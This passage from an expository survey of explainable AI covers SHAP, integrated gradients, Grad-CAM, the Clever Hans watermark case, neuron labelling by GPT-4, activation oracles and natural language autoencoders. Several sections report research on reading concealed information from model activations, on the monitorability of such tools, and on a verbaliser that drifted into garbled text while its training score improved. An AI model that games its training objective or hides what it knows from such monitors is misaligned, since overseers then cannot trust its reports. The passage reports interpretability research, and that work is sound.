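(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

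where M is the number of features, s is the number present in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine weighs 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights over all subsets returns the Shapley values exactly. A later version for models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of the trees instead, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) recounts.

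The main argument for SHAP is a theorem. Among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The contributions, added to the starting value, equal the model's output. This rules out the obvious shortcut of removing one feature at a time. In the example above, removing A costs 0.40 and removing B costs 0.60, which makes 1.00, more than the model's entire output.
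- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input receives nothing, which rules out credit for a word that isn't in the email.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its score can't fall. This rules out a method under which a developer makes a model depend more on income and then sees income's score go down.

LIME with its usual settings can violate the first and third properties. The theorem, however, holds only once somebody has decided what "absent" means. Filling in missing values from all applicants gives different Shapley values than filling them in from approved applicants only, and both sets of values have all three properties.

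Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. When a patient has both, the Shapley value gives each symptom 1 point, which matched the most common answer among 30 people better than the alternatives did. This is evidence that people find the rule fair, but not that users can learn what they want to know about a model from the numbers. Researchers have tested that separately.

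### Integrated gradients

Kernel SHAP needs many runs of the model, and a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation, because a computer can calculate the gradient for all inputs at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly.

The gradient alone is a poor explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero because a slight change in the input doesn't change the output, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

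Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline input and move in a straight line to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way. For input x and baseline x′, feature i receives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the input the full credit of 1. For a real network, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The contributions should add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline, so a developer can check whether the program used enough points.

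The baseline represents the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture for image networks and a list of zeros for text, and they advise checking that the network's output for the baseline is close to zero. They accept that random noise would also qualify for images. The choice matters because the formula multiplies by each input value's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the network used it to recognise a black cat.

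They defend the method with a longer list of properties than Lundberg and Lee's:

| Property | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline | Credit that is left over or counted twice |
| Sensitivity | If one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that feature gets some credit | Plain gradients, which can give it zero |
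| Implementation invariance | Two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions | Methods whose scores depend on how a network is wired |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Credit for irrelevant inputs |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | Scores that change when a developer merely combines models |
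| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit | Favouring whichever feature comes first |

Integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and has all six properties. The Shapley value also has all six, but it averages over many paths, one for each order of the features. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues rightly call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. The properties rule out many bad methods but leave at least two good ones, so a user still has to know what each one measures.

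They also report using attributions to find a design flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given protein. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

### Grad-CAM

Scores for single pixels are often too scattered to read, so Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it captures the most meaningful patterns that still have a location. In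 VGG-16, this layer's feature maps are 14 by 14.

To explain the output "tiger cat", Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the tiger-cat score with respect to every number in every feature map. It averages these gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight αₖ: positive if a stronger pattern would raise the score, negative if it would lower it. It then combines the maps Aₖ position by position and replaces negative totals with zero:

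heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose one map responds to striped fur and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 2 and 1, the heat map shows 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. Where they are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6 and the heat map shows zero. Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour. The process takes one run through the network and part of a run back, far less computation than running LIME's thousands of copies. However, the map is coarse and shows where the evidence was but not what it was, so a bright patch over a face could mean the eyes, the skin or the hair.

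Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a network trained to tell doctors from nurses with 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but was right only 82% of the time on a more balanced set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%. An audit of errors by gender might have found the same bias, but someone would have had to think of checking gender.

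### The horse and the watermark

The fault in the next case arose by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy.

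The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has reached the pixels. The maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag in that corner naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs had been collected automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had a copyright watermark, and the dataset's organisers and users had overlooked this for years.

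Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The edits make this better evidence than the husky experiment. The heat map only suggested where to look, and pasting in the tag confirmed it, so the finding does not depend on trusting the method that produced the heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust that method, layer-wise relevance propagation, because it fails their test of implementation invariance, yet it helped find a real fault. Ordinary testing could not have found this fault, because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs.

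Someone still has to look at the heat maps, and few people will look at thousands, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups heat maps with similar patterns. For horses it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps by eye. The network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

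### Attribution to parts of a prompt

Language models are the clearest case of black boxes with no readable substitute, and researchers have adapted attribution to them by treating parts of the prompt, the text that the model receives, as features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a feature could be a fragment of a word, a sentence or a whole document, and that the output to be explained could be the probability of one word, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct.

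The most common practical question is which source an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as giving each unit of the supplied material, such as a retrieved document or an earlier turn of the conversation, a score for its contribution to the response. One way to do this is to remove each unit in turn and measure how the probability of the response changes. Suppose a shop's assistant receives three passages from the store rules and answers that customers have 30 days to return goods. With all three passages, the model gives this answer a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.88 without the first passage, 0.09 without the second, and 0.90 without the third. The answer evidently depends on the second passage, and an employee can read that passage to check whether it says 30 days.

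If two passages state the rule, though, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. The same happens if the model learned the rule in training and would have given the answer without any passages. The first problem is an interaction, like the 0.30 that A and B added only together. LIME and SHAP can handle long inputs but include such joint effects in the scores for single features. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods that report interactions separately stop at about 20 features, which already have over a million subsets. SPEX uses codes designed for sending messages over noisy channels to choose which combinations of words to mask, then learns a simpler function from the results that includes the interactions. Its developers claim this also works for long inputs.

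A language model's output also depends on the words it has already generated. Asked for the cost of three boxes of 12 eggs at 20 cents an egg, a model may first write that there are 36 eggs and then that they cost $7.20. The final figure depends directly on the "36", and the "three" and "12" in the question affect it only through that number. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises existing methods for adding up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated word, which would miss most of this indirect influence. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph that links the prompt to the generated words and earlier generated words to later ones, then traces influence back to the prompt along all the paths.

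One can legitimately ask about either direct or indirect influence, so the same output can have several correct attributions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a single model, prompt and output, and obtains different maps depending on what each map is meant to explain. According to the paper, attribution methods for language models often leave this unstated. The loan applicant's income had the same ambiguity, but a table with two columns could show both direct and indirect influence. Readers can't tell what a map of coloured words is meant to explain unless someone writes it down.

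Integrated gradients also needs dozens or hundreds of passes through the network, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as too much computation for a model with a trillion parameters. Customers who can reach a model only over the internet can't compute gradients, and they pay for every altered prompt they send. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a separate explainer for them. Given a prompt and a chosen part of the response, it picks out the sentences of the prompt that influenced that part most, without sending the language model any further queries. This saves money, but Rudin's objection applies again, because the explainer never checks its choice of sentences against the model's behaviour on that prompt.

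## The case for language models as explainers

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM produce numbers, coloured words or heat maps that somebody still has to interpret. A language model can do part of that work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that earlier tools for studying a network's internals "don't speak for themselves", because only trained researchers can interpret what they produce. A loan officer can read a language model's written explanation without such training and ask the model about anything it leaves out.

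The other argument is that language models can save labour. Researchers used to inspect neurons, the individual units of a network, by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* points out that this doesn't scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Even GPT-2, an early and small language model, has 307,200 neurons, which would take one person about 13 years of full-time work to inspect at five minutes each. OpenAI also expects the explanations to improve as the models that write them improve.

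The obvious objection to using a language model as an explainer is that it is also a black box, and one that is very good at sounding plausible. Researchers have no set of correct explanations to grade it against, so they grade it on something they can measure instead. This is a serious problem when the model translates another network's activations into English, though it matters little when the model only rewords an attribution.

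### Putting attributions into words

In the most modest use, a language model interprets the user's questions and existing methods produce the explanations. TalkToModel (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) lets people ask questions about a model in conversation. Suppose a loan officer asks why the loan model refused an applicant. A language model translates the question into a command in a small formal language, an ordinary program runs the command using a method such as LIME, and a template turns the result into a sentence. If the officer then asks what would have happened with an income of 62, the language model writes a new command and the program reruns the loan model with that income. The language model can mistranslate a question, but it can't make up the answer, because every number comes from the program.

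Explingo, by Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), gives the language model more freedom. One language model receives SHAP contributions and writes a short narrative about them, and another grades the narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The loan applicant's contributions, relative to the average applicant, were −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debts and −0.6 for years in the job. In a good narrative, the language model would write that her short time in the job counted most against her, followed equally by her below-average income and above-average debts. Adding "because short tenure suggests instability" would make the narrative sound better informed, but the contributions don't support that explanation.

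Accuracy here means agreement with the attribution. If SHAP filled in missing values with impossible applicants and its contributions are misleading as a result, a narrative that reports them correctly still gets a perfect accuracy score. Prose can also hide the baseline from which a contribution was measured. A reader who sees only "Her income counted against her" has no reason to ask about it.

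### Explaining from examples

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) did without the attribution method. They gave a language model a list of inputs with the target model's outputs and asked which features mattered most. For the loan formula, the list might begin like this:

| Income | Debts | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 2 | −1.1 |
| 50 | 15 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | −0.6 |
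| 40 | 15 | 5 | −0.5 |

The score changes most in the last row, so a language model could reasonably answer that years in the job mattered most. LIME would fit a formula to thousands of such copies, whereas the language model has to infer the pattern from a short list. But the language model can answer in ordinary words and use what the columns mean.

Knowing what the columns mean can also mislead a language model. Because it was trained on a good deal of text about lending, it might say that the network that relied on postcodes used income, which lenders usually care about, whatever the list showed. Renaming the columns A, B and C prevents this, but also stops the language model from using its knowledge where that would help.

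One way to grade a language model's choice of important features is to change those features and see whether the target model's output changes more than when other features are changed. This checks the choice against the target model, but only for sensitivity near one input. It doesn't test any reason the language model gives for why a feature mattered.

### Labelling the parts of a network

Explaining single outputs leaves the inside of the network untouched. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the OpenAI paper that shares its title with the announcement, tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Their explainer was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure, which for each neuron goes as follows:

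1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show GPT-4 such texts, with the neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word), and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label, but not the activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test text.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

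The score is the correlation between the two. If a is the actual activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, it is

Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

A label scores well if it predicts when the neuron is active on the test text, but it can do this and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't", GPT-4 labels it "the word stop", and the test text is ten excerpts of 64 tokens each. In five of them the neuron is active once, on "don't stop", and the other five are random text in which the word never occurs. The simulator picks exactly the right five tokens out of 640, so the label scores a perfect 1. Adding five excerpts that mention a bus stop lowers the score to 0.71. Random text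 seldom contains such cases, so the method is biased towards broad labels. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, makes the same criticism and also uses "stop" as its example.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes:

1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

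In this test, a label has to predict the activations that affect what the network does next. The test takes much more computation than correlation, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI says most of these neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, even though the test text included passages chosen because the neuron was highly active. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply as the network under study got larger. Stronger explainers did better, but GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations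 of Neurons* (2023), an independent test, found that even the most confident labels were far from faithful.

### From neurons to dictionary features

The scores are low partly because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and recipes, so that no short label fits. Bills and colleagues looked for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to label. They alternated between writing a label for a combination and adjusting its weights to better fit the predictions made from the label. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718. But the adjustment increases the score directly, so part of that gain shows only that the search worked.

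Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better units than single neurons, without using labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild the target model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. For example, it might rebuild an activation as 0.8 of one pattern plus 0.3 of another. Researchers call these patterns features, though "dictionary features" avoids confusion with input features such as income. Dictionary features often correspond to a single recognisable topic or turn of phrase, but the autoencoder doesn't name them, so language models label them much as they label neurons.

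*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a typical method, which rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and asks GPT-4 to label a feature from five of the 20 excerpts with the highest activations. It then tests the label on five other high-activation excerpts and five random ones. The test includes high-activation excerpts because most dictionary features would hardly be active in a random sample of 640 tokens. Other methods give the explainer different input. The one in *Circuit Insights* (2025) sorts the high-activation excerpts into five groups and writes a label for each.

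The baseline score for dictionary features is above zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) ran the procedure on a sparse autoencoder with random, untrained weights. Its features scored much worse than those from trained autoencoders, but their average was still clearly above zero.

EleutherAI's tools, which have labelled millions of dictionary features, use simpler tests that smaller and faster models can run. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and checks whether they fit the label. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on excerpts where the feature is active and the accuracy on excerpts where it isn't, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

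A rule can score well on these tests without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results that the website Neuronpedia had stored for 500 dictionary features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the active excerpts, Neuronpedia had cut the text so that the highest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. The original neuron scores have the same problem. OpenAI's files list each neuron's high-activation texts first, and a rule that predicts activity in the first five texts, whatever they contain, had a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen picked that rule after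 seeing the data, which makes its result look better than it should.

Labels do carry information once these cues are gone. On text cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions of activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among 49 dictionary features. A labelling score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from shuffled labels or from a rule that ignores labels.

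### Agents that run their own experiments

All these labels come from text collected beforehand. If that text never mentions bus stops, the explainer has no evidence of whether the neuron responds to them. A researcher would write a sentence about a bus stop and check the neuron's response.

Atkinson and Feucht describe two systems that do something similar. SASC uses a language model to summarise the short phrases that a unit responds to most strongly. The model then writes new text to fit the summary, and SASC scores the summary by how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text. On artificial units whose correct descriptions the researchers knew, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. However, the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier.

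MAIA (multimodal automated interpretability agent) studies image networks and decides what to try next. When a user asks what a certain neuron responds to, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could also process images, writes short programs that call a set of tools. These tools can fetch the images that activate the neuron most, generate a new image from a description, edit an image, or record a result for later steps. If the top images all show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate a dog on a beach and an empty lawn and compare the activations. It has also looked for classes that an image classifier recognises better in some forms than in others.

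MAIA's developers tested its labels against labels from an older program and from people who had the same tools as MAIA. For each label, a fresh copy of GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven of images unrelated to it. Another copy received all 42 descriptions and picked, for each label, the seven most and seven least likely to activate the neuron. A label did well if images made from the first group activated the neuron much more than images made from the second. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to the older program's and slightly preferred them to the human ones.

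This test favors labels that lead to images with high activations, so its bias is opposite to that of the correlation score. If a neuron responds to any striped animal, the label "zebras" leads to seven zebra pictures and passes easily, although it leaves out tigers. As with "the word stop", people can notice the omission only if the missing case comes up.

### Asking questions about an activation

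A label describes one unit over many texts, but a developer may want to know what a network's activation contains at one moment, just before the network gives a strange answer. Labelling every active dictionary feature at that moment would produce a long list of phrases. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows that a language model can be trained to label a dictionary feature from its pattern of numbers alone, without example texts.

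Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in general. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, a program adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

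new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the program adds (0, 5) to h to get (3, 9). The oracle can therefore take activations of very different sizes from different layers, and differences between two activations, without any adjustment.

Training needs questions whose answers the researchers already know. They used three kinds:

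| What the target model read | Example question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation in which instructions gave the assistant a personality | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions |
| A text from one of seven labelled datasets | Is this statement true? | The dataset's label |
| Ordinary text and conversations | Which tokens came just before this? | The text itself |

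The last kind can supply unlimited examples because any text works. About a million examples were enough. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a target model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

In every row, the oracle is rewarded for reproducing an answer that the researchers got from the text or its label, not from the target model's computation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. Its answer would then be true of the text but might be unrelated to how the target model used it.

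Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could recover facts that were not in the prompt. They trained several models on invented biographies of 100 people, which included details such as each person's favourite food and sport. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle for one of that person's details. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles evidently recovered some information that was not in the text, but they were usually wrong. The facts may also have been hard to recover from those activations, since the models did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no choices. Oracles also did better than other methods that read a model's internals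 at revealing information that models had been trained to conceal.

A user can't easily tell an activation oracle's good answers from its bad ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle's reply as a plain sentence "with no sign of certainty". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer when confidence is low, because the oracles aren't trained to express doubt.

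### Translating an activation into English and back

An oracle also needs a question, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong may not think of the right one. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations without being given a question. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about this, and add that an oracle asked whether the user was Russian might have guessed yes.

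The tool, a natural language autoencoder or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to turn the text back into the same activation. The researchers' own example follows one activation through both:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a rhyming couplet. The researchers take its activation at the line break, about two thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
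2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one word. It writes several short paragraphs about humorous verse, which repeatedly suggest that the next line will end with "rabbit".
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where the activation came from, reads this text and nothing else. It produces a new list of numbers.
4. A program compares the new list with the original.

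If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average over many activations of

‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

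If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

Training can't begin with two plain copies of the target model, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it would write nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This training alone gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4.

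Training then continues without summaries. At each step, the verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the originals. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that led to smaller errors become more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to its initial style. This training raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

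The researchers also used the couplet to check the description against the model's behaviour. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the results, and added a scaled version of it to Claude's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the edit succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. This is good evidence that the part of the activation the verbaliser described as a coming rhyme affected the rhyme Claude wrote.

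The same description contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which matches nothing in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the claims about the text in NLA descriptions are false, and that this share hardly changes during training. General themes are more often right than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Developers most want to read claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked in the same way.

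The training objective rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even if the text is false or unreadable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The starting summaries and the penalty on changes of style keep the descriptions readable. However, the summaries began as Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a language model, and the researchers accept that they introduce unknown biases.

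Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, just as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They also caution that, although editing a description can change what the model does, the steering experiments don't establish whether the activation was a plan, a belief or a copy of an instruction.

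Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it on one publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï suggests adding such altered copies to the training, so that a verbaliser would be rewarded only for descriptions that rule them out. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead trains the describing model on preferences between descriptions, aiming to reduce false claims.

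## The case for testing systems rather than explaining them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat their tool's descriptions as hypotheses that still need to be confirmed. If an explanation has to be tested anyway, a hospital could skip it and just test the model. Some medical researchers and philosophers hold a similar view, that a system is safe to use once trials have shown that its outputs are good enough. They argue that an account of its inner reasoning adds little to that evidence and can mislead.

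### What a supervisor needs to know

A radiologist who works with a model that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays has to decide how far to rely on it. For that, she needs to know how often it fails and on which patients. Suppose the hospital runs the model on 1,000 X-rays that specialists know to show a collapsed lung:

| X-ray machine | Collapsed lungs | Missed by the model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
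| Fixed | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Portable | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

The overall figure makes the model look fairly safe, but the breakdown tells her to read portable X-rays carefully herself, even when the model finds nothing. (A full test would also count false alarms.)

A randomised trial can measure whether a model helps patients, as well as whether it is accurate. A hospital randomly chooses which patients' doctors see the model's output, then compares how patients fare with and without it. If doctors ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones, that affects the result too.

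A local explanation doesn't give any of these figures. A heat map over the lung could look just as convincing on a portable X-ray as on a fixed one. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for an individual patient, because the user often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition.

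Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but largely concede this point for images. A doctor can see that a heat map highlights a kidney, but she can't know whether the model detected the kidney or responded to something else in the same patch. They think the objection is weaker for health records. A doctor who learns that a patient's weight and blood sugar drove a prediction may be able to judge whether that makes sense.

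An explanation may also falsely reassure people, since they more readily believe one that confirms what they already think. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding". Users wrongly believe they understand the black box better, while its opaque function still makes the decision. A radiologist who checks an X-ray less carefully because the heat map covers the lung would be better off without the heat map. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on decision support for clinicians, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

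Ghassemi would keep explanations for some uses. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. She objects to the explanation that a doctor sees beside a single prediction, so her criticism doesn't apply to the kind of work that uncovered the watermark on the horse photographs.

### Medicines with no known mechanism

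Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that if good evidence of benefit is enough for a drug, it should be enough for a model. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position "reliabilism" and describes its rationale as a consistency argument that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

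London is replying to a demand, dating back to early expert systems such as MYCIN, that a system justify its advice with causal knowledge of its field. The aspirin and lithium cases suggest that medicine often lacks such knowledge, so doctors would be holding models to a standard that their own treatments don't meet. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. If that is right, letting doctors overrule a model whenever its reasons look odd could make decisions worse.

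Cinà and colleagues reply that some medical tools, unlike aspirin, require some knowledge of how they work. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because somebody has to control the ways the machines can fail. This example supports their case only in part, since a radiographer knows how the machine works in general but doesn't receive a separate explanation for each picture. Their stronger argument is that a model may become less reliable when its input data change. A new scanner can change every image that a model receives, while an aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, so evidence from a trial may go out of date sooner for a model than for a drug.

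### Certifying outputs

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by nearly 50 researchers including Ghassemi, restates the case for a wider range of systems, including large language models. It distinguishes trust, or psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, or practical dependence on a system because its outputs have been consistently good. Post-hoc explanations are meant to build trust. The paper instead proposes protocols to establish grounds for reliance. Qualified experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making any claim about its internals.

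Afroogh and colleagues also call explaining a black box paradoxical, for much the same reason that Rudin gives against imitations. Their argument likewise doesn't cover counterfactual explanations. They offer more useful evidence about existing tools, citing a review by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. Developers made the least use of the approach that contributed most to users' understanding, in which user and system adapt to each other. Afroogh and colleagues object only to post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust. They accept that the same tools can help with debugging, and favour interpretable models.

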